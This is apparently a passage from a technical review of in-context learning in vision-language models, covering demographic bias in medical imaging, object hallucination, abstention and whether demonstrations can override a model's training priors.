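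Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, measured accuracy on 286 published radiology cases. They found 10 significant differences by race and 4 by sex, none of them with step-by-step prompts, and suggest that such prompts may reduce bias. But they made 216 comparisons by race and, by the same design, 72 by sex, without correcting for the number of tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 11 significant differences by race and 4 by sex. The study is therefore weak evidence that naming a demographic group changes accuracy or that step-by-step prompts help.

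Shen and colleagues named the group in both the demonstrations and the query, and GPT-4o-mini still had large calibration gaps. They did not run the same test without naming the group, so their results don't show whether naming it made the gaps larger or smaller.

### Training the model to ignore the group

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) change the model itself in *FairLLaVA*. They train a 7-billion-parameter model to write reports on medical images while discouraging it from keeping information about the patient's age, sex or race. Training changes only the connector and some small adapters.

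A small classifier tries to guess the patient's group from the activity in the middle of the language model. In each training step, the researchers first improve the classifier, then freeze it and update the adapters so that its guesses become less informative. For a batch of $B$ patients, let $a_i$ be patient $i$'s group, $h_i$ the model's internal activity for that patient, and $\phi(a \mid h)$ the probability the classifier gives to group $a$. The penalty is

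$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log \phi(a_i \mid h_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\log \phi(a_i \mid h_j)$$

The first term measures how well the classifier guesses a patient's group from that patient's activity, and the second measures how well it would do with another patient's. In a large batch with equal numbers of women and men, a classifier that always assigns 90% probability to the correct sex produces a penalty of about 1.1. If it can only assign 50% to each sex, the penalty is zero. A separate part of the training objective rewards accurate reports, so that the model doesn't discard useful medical information along with information about the group.

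The main test used chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, with about 400,000 images for training and 2,500 for testing. The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, an existing model for the same task. RadGraph-F1 measures how closely the findings and body parts mentioned in a report match those in the radiologist's, and GREEN uses a language model to score clinically important errors. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The gaps are the differences between the best and worst groups.

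| Result | LLaVA-Rad | FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall RadGraph-F1 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| Overall GREEN | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| Age gap, RadGraph-F1 | 20.0 | 5.6 |
| Age gap, GREEN | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Race gap, RadGraph-F1 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Race gap, GREEN | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Sex gap, RadGraph-F1 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Sex gap, GREEN | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Five of the six gaps shrank, the age gap in RadGraph-F1 sharply. The race gap in GREEN grew, and overall quality fell slightly on both measures. An analysis of 2,000 of the test reports includes only 87 from the youngest age group and 51 from Hispanic patients, and Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps vary widely when they resample the data.

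On the Spanish chest X-rays, the benefit nearly disappeared. The age gap fell from 31.5 to 30.5 in GREEN and from 3.9 to 3.5 in RadGraph-F1. The paper's headline score makes the improvement look larger because it divides overall quality by one plus the gap, so it can rise sharply when a gap already close to zero shrinks slightly. For RadGraph-F1, the sex gap fell from 0.19 to 0.04 points and the headline score rose by 17%, although overall quality rose by only 2%.

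Independent work gives the underlying idea some support. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) mathematically erased information about age, sex and race from the internal representations of chest X-rays. Classifiers that used the edited representations differed less between age groups in how often they labelled sick patients healthy. Unlike the correlation removal that backfired on census tables, their method applies the same transformation to every patient, so the edit itself does not reveal a patient's group.

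FairLLaVA can be used without knowing a new patient's group, which is an advantage over CALIN and over naming groups in the prompt. But it requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital that uses a closed commercial model can't apply it. It also requires demographic labels for the training patients and, for the Boston data, about 17 hours on eight graphics processors. Even its smallest experiment used about 8,000 skin images for training, 50 times as many as the largest demonstration set in BiasICL.

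## Invented objects and unanswerable questions

Shukor and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on demonstrations and hallucination in 2023, a year before Jiang and colleagues raised their question. They tested ten open models from the OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS families, with 3 to 80 billion parameters. They chose demonstrations at random, used up to 32 at a time and averaged three runs.

Newer models have long since replaced all ten, and 32 demonstrations is still a few-shot prompt. The results are most useful for understanding why demonstrations can improve abstention but also lead to more invented objects.

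### Better captions with more invented objects

The caption test used 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The researchers measured caption quality with CIDEr (here multiplied by 100) and hallucination with CHAIR. Their appendices list the scores at each set size for four models, all with about 9 billion parameters. The last four columns show the share of captions that mention an invented object.

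| Model | CIDEr, 4 → 32 demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v1 | 75.4 → 83.8 | 13.5% | 13.8% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 87.4 → 99.6 | 5.0% | 6.9% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| IDEFICS | 100.5 → 103.2 | 9.4% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| IDEFICS, instruction-tuned | 133.9 → 136.6 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

In OpenFlamingo v2, four demonstrations reduced the share from 7.2% to 5.0%, but 32 raised it to 9.0%, while caption quality improved at every step. Shukor and colleagues conclude that larger sets amplify hallucination, but the table clearly supports this for only one model. In the other three, the share rose by 0.6 points or less between 4 and 32 demonstrations, and for the ordinary IDEFICS model the rise was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers report that the effect was worst in models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and weaker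 in those with 80 billion, but they show those scores only in a chart.

CIDEr scores and hallucination can rise together because CIDEr rewards word sequences that also appear in human captions. Suppose a photograph shows a man at a table with a pizza, and the human caption is "A man is cutting a pizza on a wooden table."

| Demonstrations | Model's caption | Objects named | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
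| None | Homemade pizza night | Pizza | None |
| 32 | A man is cutting a pizza on a table next to a cup | Man, pizza, table, cup | Cup |

The first caption shares one word with the human one. The second repeats most of it, so it scores far higher despite the cup.

The second caption also names more objects, which gives it more chances to be wrong. The two versions of CHAIR make it possible to estimate how much this matters. If each faulty caption contains one invented object, the average number of objects named per caption is

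$$m \approx \frac{\text{CHAIR}_s}{\text{CHAIR}_i}$$

For OpenFlamingo v2, this gives an estimated 1.21 objects with 4 demonstrations and 1.34 with 32, an 11% increase. Over the same range, the share of named objects that were invented rose from 4.15% to 6.70%, a 61% increase. Longer lists of objects therefore explain only a small part of the rise. The estimate would be off if captions with several invented objects became more common, but the model clearly also made more errors per object.

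### Imitating style, copying content and neglecting the image

Demonstrations teach a model how captions are usually written, and they can do this without pictures. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the demonstrations given to IDEFICS-9B and measured the effect. With 16 sample captions and no sample pictures, the model's captioning scores were on average 31 points higher than without demonstrations. Including the pictures added another 20 points, so most of the improvement came from the text.

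Sample captions without pictures can also make a model invent more objects. In Shukor and colleagues' tests, IDEFICS-9B invented an object in 5.0% of captions when the prompt had no examples. With two sample captions and no pictures, the rate rose to 31.4%, even though CIDEr improved from 40 to 63. With four complete demonstrations, the rate was 9.4%. For the instruction-tuned version, the three rates were 5.6%, 18.3% and 3.8%.

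Shukor and colleagues normally used the prompt with two captions and no pictures as their "zero-shot" baseline, which affects how to interpret the main result. In IDEFICS-9B, four demonstrations greatly reduced hallucination compared with that baseline but nearly doubled it compared with an empty prompt. The improvement in OpenFlamingo v2 with four demonstrations may also be partly due to a poor baseline.

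Copying whole captions is unlikely to have caused the rise. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues found that exact copies were extremely rare when they chose demonstrations at random, as Shukor and colleagues did. Copies were common when they chose demonstrations that resembled the query and put the most similar one last. In that setup, the model repeated the last caption word for word in 24% of cases with four demonstrations and 4% with 32. If copying caused the extra invented objects, larger sets should have reduced them.

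Models may still borrow common phrases from the sample captions. When Bertini Baldassini and colleagues paired the captions with the wrong pictures, the model overused the captions' most frequent words and phrases, more so with 32 demonstrations than with 4. A model that does this would tend to mention objects that are common in the captions whether or not they are in the photograph. With correctly paired pictures, though, the model's word frequencies were similar to those of the sample captions, so this explanation for invented objects applies best to carelessly assembled sets.

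The remaining explanation is that models give too little attention to images. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) links hallucinations to words that depend mainly on the preceding text. A long prompt full of captions adds a lot of preceding text. In *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that only 28% of a model's attention went to image tokens when the prompt contained demonstrations. They trained multipliers that can increase the weight of image tokens, one per image in each of the first layer's attention heads. A model with 32 heads needs only 160 multipliers for five images, four in the demonstrations and one in the query. After training, the share of attention on images rose to 46.7%.

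But Chen and colleagues also found that some newer models use the pictures when a task requires them. The researchers built tasks meant to be unsolvable without the images in the demonstrations, such as working out an unstated arithmetic rule. Qwen2-VL scored 41% on average with only the text of four demonstrations and 78% when the pictures were included. Idefics3, which has a similar number of parameters, improved much less, from 29% to 42%.

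Changing how a model divides its attention would be a good way to test whether it invents objects because it neglects the image. Two studies have done this, but neither counted invented objects. Chen and colleagues' multipliers left the CIDEr scores of COCO captions almost unchanged. *Make LVLMs Focus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shifted attention towards relevant parts of the images and towards the demonstrations most similar to the query, without any training. With eight demonstrations, the average CIDEr score of four models on COCO rose from 112.5 to 116.7. As the pizza example shows, the score could rise whether the models invented fewer objects or more.

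Newer models also have less to learn about caption style from demonstrations. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-VL's CIDEr score was 120.1 without demonstrations and 120.2 with four, and two other models' scores changed just as little. If imitating style caused the rise in OpenFlamingo v2, the effect may be weaker in models that already write captions in the expected style. Confirming this would require counting the invented objects in their captions.

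### Learning to decline

Demonstrations had the opposite effect on abstention. Shukor and colleagues tested this with 8,000 questions from the TDIUC dataset, 22% of which made no sense for the image. For example, a question might ask the colour of a car in a photograph without one. The model had to answer such questions with the keyword "doesnotapply".

A short calculation separates the two rates that the F1 score combines, the shares of unanswerable and of sensible questions that the model declines. Let $F$ be the F1 score and $a$ the share of all questions for which the model correctly decides whether to decline. The share of all questions that it rightly declines is then

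$$t = \frac{F\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F)}$$

Dividing $t$ by 0.22 gives the share of unanswerable questions declined. The share of sensible questions wrongly declined is $(1-a-0.22+t)/0.78$. The last two columns are approximate because the 22% is rounded.

| Model, 4 → 32 demonstrations | F1 | Unanswerable questions declined | Sensible questions wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v1 | 31.0 → 63.9 | 33% → 83% | 22% → 22% |
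| OpenFlamingo v2 | 28.3 → 56.4 | 24% → 61% | 13% → 16% |
| IDEFICS | 32.0 → 67.5 | 27% → 86% | 12% → 19% |
| IDEFICS, instruction-tuned | 29.9 → 72.8 | 20% → 71% | 4% → 7% |

All four models became much better at recognising unanswerable questions, but three of them also refused answerable ones more often. At the start, with four demonstrations, all four had F1 scores below 36, the score a model would get by refusing every question.

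The improvement doesn't show that a large set is necessary. Because the researchers picked demonstrations at random, a set of four had a 37% chance of containing no unanswerable question, while a set of 32 contained about seven on average. Larger sets therefore tended to include more examples of refusal, and a small set with several such examples might have worked as well.

Part of the improvement could have come from learning the keyword. Shukor and colleagues checked this with OpenFlamingo v1 by adding an instruction that explained when to use the keyword. Without demonstrations, the instruction raised the F1 score from 25.6 to 32.2. With 16 or more demonstrations, it made no difference. The score reached 63.9 with 32 demonstrations, so the model must have learned more from them than the keyword.

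When the researchers told the same model not to mention anything absent from the image, the share of captions with an invented object rose slightly for every number of demonstrations tested, for example from 13.5% to 15.3% with four.

The difference between the two kinds of hallucination probably comes from what the demonstrations show. A refusal in the prompt is a direct example of the desired behaviour, but a correct caption lists only what is in the picture. It doesn't indicate that the writer left out a cup because there wasn't one.

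TDIUC is also an easy test of abstention because its unanswerable questions are unrelated to the image. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test relevant questions that can't be answered from the image. An example of this harder kind of question is whether a blurred X-ray shows a fracture.

### Bad examples and self-correction

Shukor and colleagues also tried three ways of getting more out of the same demonstrations. One shows the model a labelled good and bad answer for each sample image, then asks for a good one. People wrote the good answers, and the bad ones came from the model's earlier output. The researchers tested this method only on explanations of answers, scored with CIDEr, though it seems well suited to reducing hallucination, since a bad caption could contain an invented object. OpenFlamingo v2's score rose from 61.4 to 70.8 with 4 demonstrations but fell from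 80.5 to 73.2 with 32. Some of the explanations still contained made-up details.

Another variant has the model check itself in two steps.

1. The model answers the question as usual, using ordinary demonstrations.
2. A second prompt asks whether the image makes it possible to answer the question, with demonstrations labelled yes or no. If the model says no, the keyword for declining replaces its first answer.

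The third variant prompts the model to answer the question and judge its relevance in a single response. The table shows F1 scores for abstention.

| Method | OpenFlamingo v2, 4 | OpenFlamingo v2, 32 | IDEFICS, 4 | IDEFICS, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 28.3 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 67.5 |
| Self-correction, same number in both steps | 42.5 | 60.2 | 43.2 | 68.6 |
| Self-correction, always 32 in the second step | 47.3 | 59.9 | 49.6 | 69.0 |
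| Answer and relevance together | 30.0 | 59.1 | 37.8 | 67.6 |

An ordinary prompt with 32 demonstrations did better in both models than self-correction with 36, four in the first step and 32 in the second, which was the setup where self-correction appeared to help most. With 32 demonstrations in each step, self-correction improved results by only one to four points.

Self-correction also makes a model more cautious, because the second step can turn an answer into a refusal but never the reverse. By the same calculation as before, with 32 demonstrations in each step, OpenFlamingo v2 declined about 77% of the unanswerable questions, up from 61%, but it also wrongly declined 22% of the sensible ones, up from 16%.

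For captions, the researchers adapted the third variant by adding a list of the objects in the picture to each demonstration. With 32 demonstrations, this reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 9.6% to 7.7% in IDEFICS-9B, with no loss of quality. In OpenFlamingo v2, it raised the share from 9.0% to 10.7% and lowered CIDEr by five points, so a developer would have to test the method on each model.

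### Tests on current models

No published study appears to have counted invented objects or abstentions in a current vision-language model as the number of demonstrations grows into the hundreds, either for everyday photographs or for medical questions and reports. Several recent studies come close, but each leaves out part of the question.

*CaMML* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a module that condenses three similar examples and passes them to the model. On POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in an image, its 7-billion-parameter version scored 86.4, compared with 85.9 for LLaVA-1.5, a model of the same size without the module. The gain is tiny, and because the module was trained, the result is a poor guide to what ordinary demonstrations would do.

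*LIVE* (2026) measures hallucination in prompts with several images. With 5 to 10 images, diverse sets generally led to more hallucination than uniform ones. These images were not solved examples, but the finding is a warning for anyone who curates demonstrations for fairness, since including every skin tone, age group and diagnosis makes a set more diverse. *CLBench-V* (2026) tests more broadly whether models can find and apply information in a prompt that contains images. The best of six models scored only 0.2847 overall.

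In the most encouraging recent result, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used up to 32 demonstrations to reduce how often models answer from expectation instead of from the image (*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*). Their questions have a fixed set of answers, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model writes freely.

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) provides 1,000 image and question pairs covering CT, MRI, chest X-rays, heart traces and pathology slides, including three types of question designed to provoke hallucination. Researchers could test models on these pairs with 0, 10, 100 and 500 demonstrations and report wrong answers and refusals separately. They would also need to measure ordinary accuracy, because correct demonstrations can sharply reduce it in some models.

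A model that is given sample medical reports could also copy a sentence about another patient's tumour into the report of a patient who doesn't have one. Samples for similar scans may increase this risk, because IDEFICS-9B copied similar demonstrations most often. Developers might naturally choose such samples. *MedICL* (2026), for example, takes the type of scan and the part of the body into account when it uses demonstrations for medical questions. A test of report writing should therefore check how many false findings also appear in the demonstrations.

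### Choosing demonstrations to reduce hallucination

Short sample captions are the simplest form of curation to try. If each named object has a probability $h$ of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that a caption with $m$ objects contains at least one invention is

$$1-(1-h)^m$$

At OpenFlamingo v2's rate of 6.7% per object, the chance that a caption includes at least one invented object is 13% if it names two objects and 29% if it names five. Demonstrations with short captions should therefore reduce the share of faulty captions even if the model gets no better at recognising objects. But the model will also leave out more real objects, which CHAIR doesn't penalise. In a radiology report, a missing tumour can be worse than an invented one, so a test of short demonstrations has to count omissions too.

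Negative examples would give the model wrong descriptions labelled as wrong. Shukor and colleagues ran a related test in which models judged whether a caption matched an image. Each mismatched caption had a single object, attribute or relation changed, and the demonstrations included both matched and mismatched captions. With 32 demonstrations instead of none, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.5% in IDEFICS-9B and fell from 53.9% to 52.2% in OpenFlamingo v2. Guessing would give 50%. Showing these models false descriptions did not teach them to notice when one detail was false. Current models see details better, so the test is worth repeating, but there is little reason to assume that negative examples will work.

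Much stronger evidence supports examples of declining to answer, but their share of the prompt matters. The rates for IDEFICS-9B with 32 demonstrations can be applied to a hypothetical 1,000 user questions.

| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Rightly declined | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | About 189 | About 151 |
| 2% | About 17 | About 190 |

Where unanswerable questions are rare, more than nine out of ten refusals would be mistakes. Newer models can also be too cautious. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA declined 97% of unanswerable questions but also treated almost all the answerable ones as unanswerable. Gemini Flash declined 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones. After training, one model in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) abstained 3.9 points more often on questions with images, but its accuracy on yes-or-no answers fell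 by 5.9 points.

If models follow the share of refusals in a prompt as they follow the share of malignant lesions, developers should match the share of refusals to what they expect in use. As with rare cancers, this is hard in a small set. At a share of 2%, about half of all random sets of 32 would contain no refusal, while a set of 500 would contain about ten. A large set could therefore keep the share realistic and still show the model several reasons to decline. This is the best argument for expecting many-shot prompts to help with hallucination, though nobody seems to have tested it.

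The example refusals should also cover different kinds of unanswerable question. In one benchmark used in *Dr. No* (2026), questions are unanswerable because the correct answer is missing from the options, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the image. A model that has only seen refusals of nonsensical questions may not decline a sensible question about a blurred image.

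Finally, neither the image nor the question should reveal on its own that the right response is to decline. *From Knowing to Abstaining* describes a benchmark in which blanked-out table cells revealed when to decline, and a model could learn a similar shortcut from its prompt. One solution is to use each image and each question twice, once in an answerable pair and once in an unanswerable pair.

| Image | Question | Answer |
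|---|---|---|
| X-ray of a left hand | Is the left thumb broken? | No |
| X-ray of a left hand | Is the right thumb broken? | The image doesn't show this |
| X-ray of a right hand | Is the right thumb broken? | Yes |
| X-ray of a right hand | Is the left thumb broken? | The image doesn't show this |

A model can answer these questions correctly only by comparing them with the image. Half of the answers are refusals, so a developer would have to add many ordinary questions to bring that share down to a realistic level.

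## When demonstrations can override what a model learned in training

A model that reports two legs on a three-legged bird may be unable to count them, or it may be able to count but answer from its training prior that birds have two legs. Demonstrations could correct the second kind of error by showing that the task is to count what is in the picture. The distinction could matter for patients too. A model might miss cancers on dark skin because it can't recognise them, or because its training prior treats them as rare there.

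### Recalling or looking

One influential account treats in-context learning as weighing hypotheses about the task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model picks up many possible tasks in training, and that demonstrations shift probability towards the ones that fit. For a limited number of hypotheses $h$, their formula becomes

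$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_h p(\text{answer} \mid h, \text{prompt})\; p(h \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the chance of an answer if $h$ describes the task, and the second is how probable $h$ is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the second is proportional to the initial probability of $h$ times the probability of seeing these demonstrations if $h$ describes the task. The claim is that the model's answers roughly match the result of this calculation, which the model doesn't have to do explicitly.

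For the bird, two hypotheses matter: "recall the usual answer" and "look at the image". Suppose training has made the first 20 times as probable as the second, and each demonstration favours looking by a factor of 1.5. After $n$ demonstrations, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{look})}{P(\text{recall})} = \frac{1}{20} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

Looking becomes the more probable hypothesis after eight demonstrations, which multiply its odds by 25.6. Seven demonstrations multiply them by 17.1, which is not quite enough.

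Accuracy then depends on how accurately the model perceives the image. The table treats recalled answers as always right for ordinary images and always wrong for images that contradict expectations. It compares a model that counts correctly from the image 80% of the time with one that does so 50% of the time.

| Demonstrations | Probability of looking | Contradicting images, 80% counter | Ordinary images, 80% counter | Contradicting images, 50% counter | Ordinary images, 50% counter |
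|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| 4 | 20% | 16% | 96% | 10% | 90% |
| 8 | 56% | 45% | 89% | 28% | 72% |
| 16 | 97% | 78% | 81% | 49% | 51% |
| 32 | Over 99% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Demonstrations don't improve either model's underlying ability to count, however many the prompt includes. They also make the model do worse on ordinary images, because it stops using a shortcut that happened to work on them.

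The factor of 1.5 depends on which demonstrations are chosen. A demonstration with a normal four-legged dog fits both hypotheses, and it slightly favours recalling if looking sometimes leads to a miscount. Only a demonstration that contradicts expectations clearly favours looking. Suppose an ordinary demonstration multiplies the odds of looking by 0.9 and a contradicting one multiplies them by 2.5. In a set with equal numbers of both, the geometric average is 1.5, because 0.9 × 2.5 = 1.5². But if only one demonstration in ten contradicts expectations, every ten demonstrations multiply the odds by 0.9⁹ × 2.5 = 0.97, and the model would never start looking, however long the prompt. On this account, a large random sample of typical cases would not correct a false expectation. The same reasoning may help explain why ordinary captions did not stop models from inventing objects.

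### How far the account holds

Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on artificial text that followed one of five hidden rules. With up to 64 demonstrations, the models became better at continuing text that followed one of these rules. They failed when the demonstrations followed a rule that had not appeared in training, which is expected if demonstrations can only select among rules the model has already learned. In some settings, the first few demonstrations lowered accuracy before more raised it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar layout causes the initial drop, which might also explain some of the V-shaped curves that Jiang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o.

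Coin flips allow a more precise test because Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed open language models a series of flips and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. All the models initially favoured heads. Those without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. As few as three example flips significantly improved the estimates, but even 100 did not remove the error completely. Most of the errors came from inaccurate starting estimates rather than faulty updating. The models also gave more weight to recent flips than to earlier ones.

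Other results fit the Bayesian account less well. *BayesBench* (2026) repeats the coin test and finds that smaller models often stay too close to even odds, while larger ones frequently become far too certain. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a basic requirement of Bayesian learning, that a forecast should not drift on average when the model extends the data with its own predictions. They found that language models violate this requirement and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The account is therefore best used as an approximation that predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

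One refinement matters for large sets. In Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, evidence adds up more slowly than the number of demonstrations. The log odds of a hypothesis are then

$$\log \frac{P(h \mid n)}{1-P(h \mid n)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{1-P(h)} + b\, n^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the strength of the first demonstration and $\alpha$ is how quickly later ones lose value. If $\alpha$ is zero and $b$ is the logarithm of 1.5, this is the bird example, and the model tips at the eighth demonstration. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it tips only at the 55th. The probability of looking would be 47% after 50 demonstrations, 74% after 100 and 94% after 200. A strong expectation combined with diminishing evidence is thus a case where hundreds of demonstrations could achieve something that a few dozen could not.

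### Reversed labels in text models

Researchers first studied this conflict by reversing the labels on text examples. A prompt might label every happy sentence "negative" and every sad one "positive", so the model has to go against what it learned in training to follow the demonstrations.

Early results suggested that whether demonstrations could override a model's training depended on the model's size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that large models followed reversed labels, while small models mostly kept giving the usual answers even when every label in the prompt was reversed. Models that follow demonstrations more readily are also more easily misled by incorrect ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that, with 16 demonstrations, wrong labels affected larger models more than smaller ones.

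Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim about small models. They tested the LLaMA and Falcon families on nine text tasks, adding demonstrations until the context window was full. Small and large models both learned the reversed labels well enough to beat guessing. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were easier to learn than reversed labels but harder than the usual ones, which fits the idea that models weigh demonstrations against prior expectations.

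But the models remained much less certain with reversed labels than with ordinary ones, and their certainty levelled off. Explaining the reversal in the prompt helped at first but made no difference once there were many demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations cannot fully remove the effect of expectations from training.

A year later, Agarwal and colleagues reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) that large numbers of demonstrations did overcome reversed labels when models classified the sentiment of sentences from financial news. This may be compatible with Kossen and colleagues' findings, because their main evidence is about confidence, and a model can give the right answer while remaining unsure of it. The older models they tested also had small context windows, which limited the number of demonstrations. If evidence adds up slowly, as in Bigelow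 and colleagues' formula, a slow rise could look like a plateau over so few demonstrations.

Later results remain mixed. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested learned reversed labels, including two with only about 1.2 billion parameters. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), demonstrations alone did badly on a reversed reasoning task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and changing the model's weights worked much better.

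Reversed labels are an imperfect test of whether demonstrations can correct a model's false expectations about images. With reversed labels, the model has to give answers it has learned are wrong, whereas with a picture of a three-legged bird, it only has to report what is there. Overcoming a false expectation about an image could therefore be easier than learning a reversed label.

### Images that contradict expectations

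Wang and colleagues provide the most direct test with images. They built 1,160 images for five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, deciding which way an object faces, and describing where one object is relative to another. The usual answer is correct for 650 of the images. For the other 510, the researchers used Google's Gemini to change the relevant feature, creating, for example, a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign. They also used Gemini to produce the ordinary images, so that the edited ones could not be identified by a difference in style.

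Two of the researchers then answered the question for each image without knowing the intended answer. They kept an image only if both gave the intended answer and found no fault with the image. Only 36% of the edited leg images passed, compared with about 90% of the edited signs.

The researchers tested prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, using ten different sets of each size. They balanced the sets by answer and, where possible, between ordinary and edited images. Vo and colleagues had earlier found that demonstrations did little to counter such expectations. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to too few demonstrations with too little variety in the answers.

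All five model families improved with 16 demonstrations. The last column below gives the gain, calculated from the published scores for the five tasks and weighted by the number of images in each.

| Model | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | Published gain | Gain implied by task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% | 11.5 | 11.1 |
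| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% | 30.3 | 19.6 |

The published average gains for InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are larger than the gains on any single task, which were at most 6.2 points for InternVL3.5 and 4.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. The average gains and the task scores therefore cannot both be correct. For both models, the averages with 16 demonstrations match the task scores, so the error is probably in the zero-shot averages. Going by the task scores, these two families show small gains and the other three show large ones.

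Results also varied between demonstration sets of the same size. Gemma-4's accuracy at counting legs averaged 76% across the ten sets of 16 demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

### Where accuracy rose and fell

In the two largest Qwen3-VL models, nearly all the improvement came on edited images. If demonstrations only taught the models how to answer, accuracy should have improved about equally on ordinary and edited images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 0 to 16 demonstrations.

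| Task | 32B, edited | 32B, ordinary | 235B, edited | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| Overall | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model started at 86.9% on ordinary images and could have gained up to 13 points there, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference.

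The hypothesis-weighing account predicts the losses on ordinary leg counts if the model counts poorly, because such a model does better on normal animals by recalling the usual number than by counting. But the losses are uncertain. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 20.7 points overall on this task, which fits the two figures in the table only if about 70% of the images were edited. Wang and colleagues list 55%, and with that share, accuracy on ordinary animals would have risen by about six points.

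Smaller models benefited less and sometimes got worse. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, accuracy on edited images fell by 11.5 points for direction and 3.4 for spatial relations. Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on direction fell from 64% to 22% across all images. Wang and colleagues suggest that prompts of more than 100,000 tokens may have been too long for some small models. That seems unlikely, since they also report that Qwen3-VL uses 256 tokens per image, or about 8,000 for 32 images. Rostami's finding that correct demonstrations can destroy an ability in some small models fits these results better.

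Changes in answer frequency could explain some of the gains. All the edited images in the direction task show objects facing up or down, and none of the ordinary ones do. About a third of the demonstrations had these answers, so a model that followed the label frequencies would answer "up" and "down" more often and score better on edited images without reading the images more accurately. Counting has a similar problem, because normal animals in the test have two or four legs, while the demonstrations showed one, three and five legs just as often as two and four. Gains on colour and sign shape are better evidence of more accurate reading, since the same answers occur among ordinary and edited images.

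For counting, Wang and colleagues' other tests make this explanation less likely. They gave Qwen3-VL 32B several kinds of prompt with 16 demonstrations each.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy at counting legs |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals with their leg counts | 54.4% |
| Drawn shapes with their counts | 43.5% |
| Animals with their leg counts, but no question text | 38.9% |
| Animals with their colours | 34.6% |
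| Blank images with leg counts | 28.4% |
| Traffic signs with their shapes | 25.2% |

Accuracy fell below the zero-shot score when the examples paired blank images with the same kinds of answers, so label frequencies alone were not enough to improve it. Examples of counting drawn shapes helped the model count legs, which suggests that it learned something general about the task. The study's largest gain was on direction, but the researchers did not report a blank-image test for it, so that gain is one of the hardest to interpret.

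Another test added a misleading sentence before the question, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs." This lowered zero-shot counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy still reached 51.0%, compared with 53.7% without the sentence.

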